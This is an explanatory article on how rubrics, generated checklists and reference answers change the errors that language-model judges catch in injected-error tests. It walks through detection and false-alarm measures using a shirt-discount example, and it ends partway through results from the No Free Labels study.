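# How rubrics, checklists and reference answers change the errors that model judges catch

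## Model judges, injected errors and how detection is measured

A model judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, usually ones written by another language model. Developers use model judges for open-ended answers that no simple program can check, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grades inform chatbot rankings and decisions about which version of a model to release, and some developers also use them as a reward signal in training. These uses assume that an answer gets a lower grade when it contains a mistake.

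Researchers can test whether a judge catches errors by planting a known mistake in a good answer and seeing whether the judge marks the answer down. They can then repeat the test with some help for the judge, such as a list of criteria or a correct answer to compare against. The difference between the two runs shows how much the help improves detection, provided that the researchers also count how often the judge objects to answers with nothing wrong in them.

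### What a judge receives and returns

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the basic arrangements that later studies still use. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a grading instruction P, a question Q and one answer A, and returns a score, often with an explanation:

f(P, Q, A) → (explanation, score)

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and returns a verdict, which is the first answer, the second answer or a tie:

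f(P, Q, A₁, A₂) → (explanation, verdict)

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems, and ten systems already make 45 pairs. A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments, but two answers that differ in one number can easily both receive an 8.

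The default single-answer prompt in that work lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, then asks for one rating from 1 to 10. This is holistic scoring, in which the judge gives one overall grade without item-by-item criteria. The judge has to decide how much a wrong number should lower the rating.

Suppose a word problem asks what a customer pays for a 40-dollar shirt after a 25 percent discount and then 10 percent tax. A correct answer subtracts 10 dollars to get 30, adds 3 dollars of tax and ends at 33 dollars. A faulty copy calculates the discount as 8 dollars, gets 32, adds 3.20 and ends at 35.20. The wording and method are the same in both, and every step after the first follows correctly from the wrong number. A judge with a holistic prompt has to detect that 25 percent of 40 is not 8, and nothing in the prompt points to that line.

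### Four aids

A rubric is a written set of criteria or score descriptions that the judge must apply. Each item in it is called a criterion. In the shirt example, the judge might have to give 5 points for correct working and a correct total, 3 for the right method with an arithmetic slip, and 1 for the wrong method.

A generated checklist is a list of yes-or-no criteria that a model writes for one question. The judge might check whether the solution subtracts 10 dollars, applies the tax to the reduced price, and ends at 33 dollars, and the score could be the share of yes answers. The first and last items cover the injected error because they concern facts that the error changed. Coverage matters for rubrics too, since a faulty answer can satisfy every criterion in a rubric that doesn't address the discount.

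A reference answer, also called a gold answer, is an answer the experimenter gives the judge as correct or acceptable. The judge would receive "33 dollars", perhaps with the working, and would compare the submitted answer with it. A reference can also come from a model, and can therefore be wrong. Zheng and colleagues had the judge model solve the problem separately and then put its solution in the grading prompt.

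Error listing requires the judge to name each mistake before it gives a score, or before a program computes one from the list. In the shirt example, the judge would have to write down every mistake it finds in the working, or state that there are none, before grading.

These aids help the judge in different ways. A reference lets the judge compare answers instead of calculating one. A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow ones, and a good checklist includes the correct intermediate values. Error listing adds no information about the problem and only changes what the judge must write before the grade. In practice, prompts also mix these aids. The reference prompt that Zheng and colleagues printed includes the instruction to "identify and correct any mistakes", so it combines a reference with a mild form of error listing. Comparing that prompt with a bare one cannot show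 which of the two caused any difference in the results.

### How researchers build an injected-error test

An injected error is a mistake deliberately placed in an otherwise unchanged answer. The idea comes from software engineering. Engineers have planted small defects in programs for half a century to see whether their checks catch them, a practice called mutation testing (Mohammadi, 2026, *trajectory-judge*).

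The test starts from an answer assumed to be sound, and studies differ in how thoroughly they check that assumption. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested judges of AI agents that work in electronic health records, and used a run as a starting point only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. No such checker exists for long medical advice, so *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model's answers without verifying that they were free of errors. A judge's objection to an original answer can be counted as a false alarm only if the answer was verified, because otherwise the judge may have found a real mistake.

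The next step is to make a single controlled change, which a script can do when the target is a number. For example, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses fixed text edits on mathematical solutions, which shift a value by one or two, swap two digits or alter one digit, so that the wrong number stays close to the right one. Swapping digits can't create an error such as a missed drug interaction, so for errors of that kind Farrow and colleagues had a language model write the change and leave the rest of the answer alone.

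Researchers who inject an error also have to decide how far it should spread. In the shirt problem, the 8-dollar discount carries through to the total. Ghafouri did the same, updating any value in the final answer that depended on the error. The mathematical audit instead corrupted the reasoning and the final answer separately. A shirt solution with an 8-dollar discount that still ended at 33 dollars would instead test whether the judge reads the working at all.

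If the judge received only the last line of that solution, the sound and faulty copies would look identical. A judge whose verdict depends only on its input could not, on average, penalise one more than the other. Mohammadi therefore recommends recording, for every injected error, whether the change appears in the text the judge receives.

The change must also deserve a penalty. Replacing "reduces" with "cuts" doesn't make an answer worse, so a judge is right to ignore it. For the FBI benchmark, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, had people check whether each change deserved a penalty. Farrow and colleagues used a program to confirm that the edit stayed within set limits, and a second model to confirm that the error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians reviewed a subset.

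Finally, the test needs harmless edits as a control, because a judge might react to any sign of tampering. Writing "33.00 dollars" for "33 dollars" is one such edit. Ghafouri used trailing zeros like these and also reordered data fields. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that tests judges with both harmful and harmless edits. Some of its tests rewrite an answer so that the verdict should flip, while others change only layout, wording or length, which should not affect the verdict.

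Shah, Kakade and Patel used a stricter control in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). Their judges had to decide whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. For each answer that cited a replaced document, the researchers wrote a second version with the same citation but moved the question's date back to when the document was in force. A judge that objects to every old citation catches the error in the original but also wrongly rejects the second version.

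Shah and colleagues also counted a catch only when the judge gave the right reason, which most tests don't require. If a judge marks down the $35.20 answer because the explanation is too short, a test based only on grades records a catch even though the judge missed the error.

Experimenters inject errors one at a time and choose the proportion of each kind, whereas a real model may make several connected mistakes or make one kind more often than others. An injected-error test therefore measures which mistakes a judge can catch, but not how often those mistakes occur in use.

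### Why agreement with human ratings can hide missed errors

The more familiar way to validate a judge is to compare its grades with human ones, but high agreement doesn't show that the judge detects the errors people find. Suppose five of 100 answers contain a subtle error, and human graders fail only those five. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the graders on 95 of the 100 answers but catches none of the errors.

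Easy cases also inflate agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people more often when the compared systems differed more in quality. A judge can do well on a validation set that mostly pairs strong answers with weak ones by recognising general quality. Its score then gives little assurance that it can judge between two answers that differ only in the size of a discount.

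The human ratings may also be flawed. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, points out that raters can be consistent with one another and still measure something other than the quality of interest. Raters who miss the 8-dollar discount will agree with each other, and with a judge that also fails to flag it. Combining raters into one label does not fix this, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues that pooled labels can make a judge appear to match or surpass people on items where those people disagree.

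Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object in *Balanced Accuracy* that agreement statistics measure a judge's consistency with another source of labels, whereas a judge should be chosen for its accuracy against the truth. When experimenters inject an error, they know the truth because they put the error there.

### The measures

A test might start with 100 sound answers and a faulty copy of each, making 100 pairs. A judge grades all 200 answers separately and decides whether to penalise each one.

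The detection rate is the share of answers with an injected error that the judge penalises. If it penalises 80 of 100 such answers, the detection rate is 0.80. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound or harmlessly edited answers that the judge penalises. If it penalises 30 of 100 such answers, the false-alarm rate is 0.30.

The definition of a penalty depends on the set-up. A yes-or-no judge penalizes an answer by flagging it. With numerical scores, a penalty is often a drop below the original's score. Harmless edits are then essential for measuring false penalties, because an original cannot score below itself in a single grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge catches the error if it chooses the sound answer.

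Net discrimination is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. Mohammadi and Ghafouri call it paired discrimination when each faulty answer has its own sound original. Zero means the judge cannot tell faulty answers from sound ones.

The subtraction is fair because it cancels out the pairs in which the judge penalises both copies, where it objected to the answer even without the error. Suppose the judge penalises both copies in 25 pairs, only the faulty copy in 55, only the sound copy in 5, and neither in 15. These counts give the rates above, and net discrimination is again (55 − 5) / 100 = 0.50.

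Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it does not flag. Here it is (0.80 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.75. Balanced accuracy always equals (net discrimination + 1) / 2, so the two measures give the same information on different scales. A judge that flags items at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average.

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net discrimination | Balanced accuracy |
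|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A more cautious judge | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Penalises everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalises nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A judge that penalises every answer has a perfect detection rate but does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It would mark down both the 35.20-dollar answer and the 33-dollar answer every time. A study that reported only detection would rank this judge first. For the same reason, an aid that merely makes a judge harsher can look like an improvement.

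The first two rows show that net discrimination is not enough on its own either, because two judges with the same score of 0.50 can behave very differently in use. If 50 of 1,000 answers contain an error, the first judge catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly penalises 285 of the 950 sound answers, so only about one in eight of its objections is correct. The cautious judge catches 27 or 28 errors and wrongly penalises 47 or 48 sound answers, so more than a third of its objections are correct.

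Net discrimination also has a direct meaning when a judge compares two models, as Collot and colleagues show. If a share x of a model's answers contains errors, the judge will penalise a share

y = detection rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x).

The first judge in the table gives a penalty rate of 40 percent to a model with errors in 20 percent of its answers, and 35 percent to a model with errors in 10 percent. The measured gap is five points, which is the true gap of ten points multiplied by the judge's net discrimination of 0.50. If net discrimination were zero, both models would have the same penalty rate.

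Paired AUROC suits judges that return graded scores. It is the share of pairs in which the sound answer scores higher than its faulty copy, plus half the share of ties:

paired AUROC = (pairs in which the sound answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the sound answer scores higher in four of ten pairs, the two answers tie in five, and the faulty copy scores higher in one. Each tie counts as half, so the paired AUROC is (4 + 2.5) / 10 = 0.65. A value of 1 means the sound answer always scores higher, and 0.5 is chance. A judge that gives every answer the lowest possible score produces only ties, so it gets exactly 0.5. For a yes-or-no judge with one sound original per faulty copy, paired AUROC equals balanced accuracy, and both are (55 + 20) / 100 = 0.75 for the 100 pairs above.

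Paired AUROC needs no cut-off between good and bad scores, but it does not reflect the size of the difference, so 9 against 8 counts as much as 9 against 2. Each tie counts as half a win. A judge that gives 9 out of 10 to nearly everything may score the sound answer higher in two pairs out of ten and tie in the other eight. Its paired AUROC is then 0.60, although it never scored the faulty copy higher.

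## One judge tested with no aid, a rubric and a reference answer

Doddapaneni and colleagues released the FBI benchmark, an early controlled comparison of these aids, in June 2024. Their main judge, GPT-4-Turbo, graded the same faulty answers with a plain prompt, with a rubric and with a reference answer. Newer OpenAI models have since replaced GPT-4-Turbo, so its scores are now of historical interest, but later studies still copy the design and cite the results.

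### The FBI design

The researchers began with 500 prompts covering four abilities. Long-form prompts ask for general advice or stories, and factual prompts ask for objective information. Instruction-following prompts set explicit constraints, such as a four-line poem that must contain four given words. Reasoning prompts are mostly math problems. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers, and the researchers checked a quarter of them by hand. The model then inserted 22 kinds of error. Because GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, the design cannot show whether it graded its own writing more leniently than it would another model's.

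Seventeen graduate students reviewed the changes. The final set has 2,400 answers, 1,884 with an injected error and 516 with a harmless edit. Some of the harmless edits were attempted errors that the students judged not to matter. For the others, Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro paraphrased whole answers, and people checked a sample. A harmless paraphrase can therefore change many more words than an injected error does.

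### The prompts and their miss rates

With the plain prompt, the judge sees only the question and the answer, and writes an explanation followed by a score. With a shorter version, it gives only the score. The rubric prompt adds a grading rubric. An axis prompt names one quality to assess, chosen to suit the ability being tested. For factual questions, that quality is whether the answer contains fabricated content. Another version combines the axis with a rubric written for it. The reference prompt includes the original answer as the reference.

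The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. These are GPT-4-Turbo's miss rates when it graded one answer at a time:

| Prompt | Long-form | Factual | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Plain, with explanation | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Rubric | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Reference | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The judge missed more errors of every type with the rubric than with the plain prompt, and fewer with the reference answer. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggested that extra criteria might make grading more thorough without helping the judge notice subtle errors.

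The paper also tested pairwise comparison in both orders, counting the judge as correct only if it chose the original both times. It concludes that detailed rules help more in this setting, but its figures show that the improvement came from naming an axis. Rules alone raised the miss rate from 0.46 to 0.63 on factual items and from 0.35 to 0.41 on reasoning, and barely changed it for the other two abilities. Naming an axis lowered the miss rate for all four abilities, for example from 0.77 to 0.64 on long-form answers. Adding rules to a named axis made little difference.

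In one category, where the faulty answers made an unjustified assumption about the request, extra guidance made the judge prefer the faulty answer more often. The judge chose the faulty answer in both orders in 43 of 81 pairs with the plain pairwise prompt, 57 with rules, and 65 with an axis and rules.

### Which errors the rubric hid

The rubric lowered detection much more for some errors than for others. The table gives the share of errors caught in eight of the 22 categories, with the number of faulty answers in brackets.

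| Injected error | Plain | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important fact removed (69) | 36% | 1% | 48% |
| Answer does less than asked (100) | 57% | 8% | 68% |
| Requested order ignored (49) | 41% | 0% | 20% |
| Answer does more than asked (50) | 62% | 78% | 56% |
| Fact replaced by its opposite (91) | 53% | 35% | 100% |
| Spelling errors (100) | 20% | 4% | 86% |
| Wrong calculation (149) | 75% | 68% | 96% |
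| Only the final answer wrong (97) | 55% | 51% | 99% |

With the rubric, the judge caught almost no omissions but still caught most wrong calculations. The rubric improved detection in only one category, doing more than the question asked. The reference answer helped most when the error contradicted a definite statement in the original, and much less with missing facts and wrong order.

### Counting the harmless edits

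The judge missed more errors with the rubric, but it also raised fewer false alarms. It kept the same score for 71 percent of the harmless edits with the plain prompt and 96 percent with the rubric, so its false-alarm rates were about 0.29 and 0.04. Doddapaneni and colleagues noted that GPT-4-Turbo did better on harmless edits with the more detailed single-answer prompts, but they discussed this separately from the misses.

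The paper does not report net discrimination, which combines the two results, so the values below are calculated from its published rates. The last column pools all 1,884 errors.

| Prompt | False-alarm rate | Long-form | Factual | Instruction following | Reasoning | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Plain, with explanation | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
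| Rubric | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Reference | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

The rubric now beats the plain prompt on factual, instruction-following and reasoning items, and trails it slightly on long-form answers. Most of these gaps are small. With 379 to 528 faulty answers per ability, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.02 or 0.03, and perhaps the 0.06 on factual items. The reasoning gap of 0.17 is too large to explain that way. On this evidence, the rubric made GPT-4-Turbo less likely to change its score for errors and harmless edits alike, but did not clearly make it worse at telling them apart.

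When asked for an explanation, the judge caught more errors overall than when it gave only a score, but it also reacted to more harmless edits, and its net discrimination fell from 0.25 to 0.22.

The paper does not split the harmless edits by ability, so each row uses a single false-alarm rate for all four abilities. This is a weakness, because a judge may well react differently to a reworded essay and a reworded calculation. If the plain prompt's false-alarm rate on reasoning answers were 0.12, the rubric's advantage there would disappear.

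It is also unclear whether a paraphrase that scored higher than its original counted as a changed score. If it did, the plain prompt's true false-alarm rate is below 0.29. The rubric's lead on factual items would disappear if about a fifth of the plain prompt's score changes on harmless edits were increases.

Some newer work avoids part of this problem by reporting both the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which uses Claude 5.5 models as judges, reports both for every rubric.

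### The effect of the score scale

FBI's rubric prompts differed from its plain prompt in scoring scale as well as in the rubric. The rubric prompts used a scale from 1 to 3, while the plain prompt probably had a top score of 10. The paper does not state the plain prompt's scale, but the researchers adapted that prompt from Zheng and colleagues, whose version uses 1 to 10, and FBI's reference runs also have a top score of 10.

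A short scale can hide an error even if the judge notices it. Suppose a judge would give the correct shirt solution from the previous section 9 out of 10 and the faulty copy 8. On a three-point scale, both might get a 3. A small change in score for a harmless paraphrase would disappear in the same way. A change of scale could therefore produce the pattern FBI found, more misses and fewer false alarms, even if the rubric's wording had no effect.

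Doddapaneni and colleagues tested part of this explanation by rerunning the rubric prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. The miss rate fell from 0.85 to 0.76 on long-form answers, from 0.73 to 0.69 on factual ones, from 0.80 to 0.72 on instruction following and from 0.33 to 0.30 on reasoning. The original, narrower scale therefore explains some of the misses, but all four rates were still higher than with the plain prompt. The paper doesn't include results for harmless edits on the wider scale, so the judge may have changed its score more often for every kind of edit.

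The results with the axis prompt are a further reason to doubt that the rubric's text was responsible. That prompt contained no rubric, but the judge's results were close to those with the rubric. It missed 83 percent of long-form errors, 74 percent of factual errors and 75 percent of instruction-following errors, and left 96 percent of harmless edits alone.

A judge may also give little weight to a rubric's content. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of the criterion while keeping 1,000 medical conversations and their answers fixed. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers from the model Gemma and 32.2 percent for answers from LLaMA.

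Another FBI result does suggest that rubric wording matters. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, was tested with general rubrics and with rubrics for the ability under test. The specific rubrics raised its miss rate from 0.41 to 0.51 on long-form errors, from 0.46 to 0.62 on factual errors and from 0.46 to 0.53 on instruction-following errors, but lowered it from 0.18 to 0.12 on reasoning errors. Both sets of runs used the same reference answer and the same scale up to 5, so this comparison isolates the rubric better than the one with GPT-4-Turbo, although it comes from a single, unusual judge.

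More recent judges also seem steadier on coarse scales. Dev and colleagues found that four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were fairly robust to rewording and layout changes when giving yes-or-no verdicts, but less so when grading school essays from 1 to 6. Many of the failures on essays must have been small, since the judges' average distance from the expected score was between 0.23 and 0.48 points. The tasks differed as well as the scales, and most tests had only ten samples, so this is weak evidence.

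A rubric can also make the scoring scale finer. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges of research agents, which search for information and write reports. Its rubric prompt averages scores on several dimensions, while its other prompt produces one overall score, a whole number. An average can take many more values, so it produces fewer ties. A tie earns the judge no credit, because the original must score strictly higher than the faulty copy. One judge, Qwen3-32B, got no credit on any of 140 reasoning errors, which is hard to explain unless it gave most pairs equal scores. When a rubric does better under this rule, some of the gain may come from breaking ties.

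### What the reference runs measured

In FBI's runs without a reference, the judge had to score the faulty copy below the original to catch the error, but in the runs with a reference, the researchers counted any score below 10 as a catch. If a judge gives 9 to both the sound and the faulty shirt solution, that is a miss under the first rule and a catch under the second.

GPT-4-Turbo gave many faulty answers a 9, which counts as catching the error. Of the 528 faulty long-form answers, 136 received a 10 and another 215 received a 9. Counting a 9 as a miss would raise the long-form miss rate from 0.26 to 0.66 and the factual miss rate from 0.11 to 0.33. A 9 may be the right grade for a spelling mistake, and 72 of the 100 misspelled answers got one. But a judge that rarely gives full marks would also be credited with these catches without detecting any errors.

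With the reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo gave a perfect score to only 63 percent of the harmless edits, a false-alarm rate of 0.37. Even so, the reference gave by far the highest net discrimination on long-form and factual answers. On instruction following, it did no better than the plain prompt. On reasoning, its net discrimination was 0.59, compared with 0.63 for the rubric, even though it had a miss rate of only 0.04 and the rubric had one of 0.33.

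Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, missed only 1 to 5 percent of errors when given a reference answer, the best result in the study, but it gave a perfect score to only 13 percent of harmless edits. Its net discrimination was 0.10 on long-form answers, 0.12 on factual ones, and 0.08 on both instruction following and reasoning. It graded 458 answers with factual errors and gave 256 of them a 9.

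The reference seems to have helped Llama somewhat. The paper's miss rates for its plain-prompt runs include impossible values above 100 percent, but the raw counts show that Llama missed 87 percent of factual errors. It left 75 percent of harmless edits alone in those runs, so its net discrimination on factual items was −0.12. With the reference, net discrimination rose to 0.12, a much smaller improvement than the fall in misses from 87 percent to 1 percent.

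The choice of reference may also have raised FBI's detection and false-alarm rates above those a judge would reach in normal use. FBI used the text from which the faulty answer was made, so the two differed only at the error. A judge could find the error by looking for the difference, which is much easier than checking an answer against a reference with different wording. The paraphrases differed from the reference almost everywhere, so a judge looking for differences could wrongly flag them.

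### Agreement with human scores

A later study, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), varied the aids while keeping the scale at 1 to 5. The researchers started with a prompt that contained both criteria and a reference answer, then removed one or both. They measured how well the judge's scores correlated with human scores on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with detailed handwritten criteria. Each judge's score was the average of five samples.

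| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Criteria helped both judges, slightly more than a reference answer did. The benefits of the two aids partly overlapped. For GPT-4o, adding criteria raised the correlation by 0.151 without a reference in the prompt, but by only 0.075 with one. The weaker judge gained more from both aids.

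These results are compatible with FBI's because the studies measured different things. The answers in Yamauchi and colleagues' test varied in overall quality, so criteria could raise agreement by helping a judge separate good answers from poor ones, even if it still missed small errors. The criteria also differed, because BIGGEN-Bench supplies criteria specific to each question.

The study also found that describing only scores 1 and 5 gave agreement at least as high as describing all five. Averaging several sampled scores helped more. For GPT-4o with both aids, the correlation was 0.635 with one deterministic score and 0.666 with the average of five sampled scores. When the judge had both criteria and a reference, asking it to reason before scoring made almost no difference.

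### The same comparison with newer judges

The closest rerun of FBI is *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, which covers tasks with images. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 with plain, rubric, axis and reference prompts. Its benchmark contains written answers about images, with 1,253 injected errors and 473 harmless edits, and generated images, with 1,844 errors and 519 harmless edits.

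The paper concludes that naming several axes makes single-answer scoring more reliable and that a general rubric alone often makes it worse. It also finds that a reference lowers the miss rate further. As with FBI, its published rates allow a calculation of net discrimination, which the paper does not include. These are averages over the four judges for written answers about images:

| Prompt | Errors missed | Harmless edits that changed the result | Net discrimination |
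|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 39.7% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Rubric | 42.5% | 54.5% | 0.03 |
| Axes | 28.5% | 66.7% | 0.05 |
| Axes and rubric | 29.1% | 66.1% | 0.05 |
| Reference | 18.9% | 77.5% | 0.04 |

Every aid that reduced misses also increased reactions to harmless edits by about the same amount. No combination of judge and single-answer prompt scored above 0.11 on these answers. On generated images, the averages ranged from 0.07 with a reference to 0.11 with a rubric, a difference too small to rank the prompts.

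Part of the apparent gain from axes may come from the counting rule. Khan and colleagues recorded a miss only if the scores on all relevant axes stayed the same. More axes give a judge more chances to change a score, whether or not the edit did any harm.

The low values may also reflect a difficult control. Annotators found the harmless edits among changes that a model had made to damage the answer, so some of the harmless ones may have looked more suspicious than an ordinary paraphrase.

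Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges needed the original that the faulty copy was made from as their reference. They generated new references that were correct but differed in wording or appearance. For written answers, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1 to 18.8 percent and Qwen's from 21.8 to 23.1 percent, so having the exact source text had made errors slightly easier to detect. For generated images, the miss rate fell from 21.7 to 16.5 percent for Gemini and from 27.8 to 17.3 percent for Qwen. The researchers attribute this drop to more varied references. But their rule, like FBI's, counts any score below the maximum as a catch, and a judge may withhold full marks from any image that looks different from the reference. The paper doesn't report how judges scored harmless edits against the new references, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

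## How a correct reference answer helps on mathematical and factual questions

In the FBI experiments, a reference answer reduced missed errors more than any other aid, but each faulty answer had been made from that same reference. Real answers differ from a reference in wording and method, and their mistakes are ones a model made on its own. The studies in this section use real wrong answers, mostly to questions with one correct result.

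### From solving to comparing

Without a reference, a judge that receives the 35.20-dollar answer to the shirt problem has to work out the price itself. It must then use its own result rather than the submitted one, even though the submission is in the prompt and can influence everything the judge writes. The judge can fail either because it cannot solve the problem or because it follows the submission's incorrect working despite being able to solve it.

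With "33 dollars" in the prompt as a reference, the judge only has to find the final amount in the submission, compare it with 33 and decide whether any difference matters. It should accept "$33.00" and penalise 35.20, and it can do both without calculating percentages. A reference helps with factual questions in the same way. A judge that can't produce the year a treaty was signed can still detect that the answer and the reference give different years.

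A reference answer helps a judge catch errors only in what the reference states. Suppose the correct discount is 10 dollars and the correct final amount is 33 dollars. If a solution uses an 8-dollar discount but still ends at 33 dollars, a judge that compares only final answers will pass it. If the reference gives only the final amount, the judge would have to check the working as it would without a reference to catch the error. If the reference includes the working, the judge can see that the 8-dollar discount conflicts with the 10 dollars stated there.

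A reference can help by supplying knowledge that the judge lacks, and by supplying a result derived without looking at the submitted answer. An expert's reference can do both. A reference that the judge itself wrote in an earlier step adds no outside knowledge, so any benefit must come mainly from having solved the problem separately.

### GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions

The best-known early test, run by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. They had GPT-4 compare the answers of two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to 10 mathematics questions. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers in both orders, for 20 judgments in total. The researchers counted a failure when GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct.

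GPT-4 failed 14 of 20 times with the default prompt, 6 times when prompted to solve the problem step by step first, and 3 times with a reference answer.

Some of the failures were on problems that GPT-4 could solve. One question asked for the total cost of five books at 20 dollars, three at 30 and two at 45, which is 280 dollars. The submitted answers were 115 and 295. As a judge, GPT-4 correctly calculated subtotals of 100, 90 and 90, but then wrote that they add up to 295 and called that answer correct. When the researchers asked it the question separately, it answered 280.

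Telling the judge to solve the problem first did not fully prevent the submitted answers from misleading it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often repeated a submitted answer's mistake in its own working, because the answers were still in the prompt. GPT-4 wrote the reference without seeing those answers, so the reference did not copy their mistakes, but it could not supply knowledge that GPT-4 lacked.

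The judge failed 6 times with the step-by-step prompt and 3 times with the reference prompt. This comparison isolates the effect of the reference better than the drop from 14 failures with the default prompt to 3, because the default prompt, unlike the other two, asks about qualities such as depth and creativity and does not tell the judge to correct mistakes.

That difference is too small to support a conclusion. Each question contributed two judgments, so a change on two questions could account for it. Even if the 20 judgments were independent, 3 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 3 to 38 percent. The test also did not measure how often GPT-4 rejected a correct answer, so it cannot show whether the reference made GPT-4 better overall at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

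### References written by experts

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ran a much larger test with human-written references. They used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, and 160 new questions on business and finance. Experts wrote the new questions and their reference answers, which took about an hour per question. For the MT-Bench questions, the researchers started from the references GPT-4 had written, found 15 of the 40 wrong or inconsistent, and corrected them.

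One of the finance questions shows how a reference can supply knowledge that a judge lacks. A company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. A judge that doesn't know the accounting rule might accept $3,000 as the expense for 2023, because that is what the company paid. The reference spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the lease, which gives $7,875 for the nine months in 2023.

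Six models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers in which any errors arose naturally. Three people labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not sure, and had to mark it incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13 percent of cases without a clear consensus. In the released data on Hugging Face's *No Free Labels* page, for example, one GPT-4o answer in a conversation about pension plans has one "Correct" label and two "Not sure" labels. Dropping the cases without consensus left 1,036 answers for single-answer grading. The researchers also built 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

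Five of the six models also served as judges. Each could reason before its verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five sampled verdicts. The models judged with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with the human reference. The single-answer prompts told the judge to identify any mistakes, both when they included a reference and when they did not, so this instruction cannot explain the difference.

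#### Reading the agreement scores

Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance. In single-answer grading, kappa equals net discrimination when exactly half of the answers are correct. By the paper's counts, about 60 percent of the retained answers were correct, so the overall single-answer kappas below are close to net discrimination.

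| Judge | Single: none | Single: own | Single: human | Pairs: none | Pairs: own | Pairs: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

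Every judge's agreement was highest when it had the human reference, in both formats. Kappa falls both when a judge rejects correct answers and when it passes wrong ones, so harsher grading alone cannot explain these gains. FBI's reference results did not rule out that explanation as clearly.

The judges did more than look for similar wording. Krumdick and colleagues also tested simple programs that chose whichever answer in a pair more closely resembled the human reference. None reached a kappa of 0.4, while the weakest judge reached 0.50 with the same references.

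#### Questions the judge could and could not answer

Because the judges had also answered the questions themselves, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. These are averages over the five judges, calculated from the published values:

| Format | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Right | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
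| Single | Wrong | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Pairs | Right | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Pairs | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

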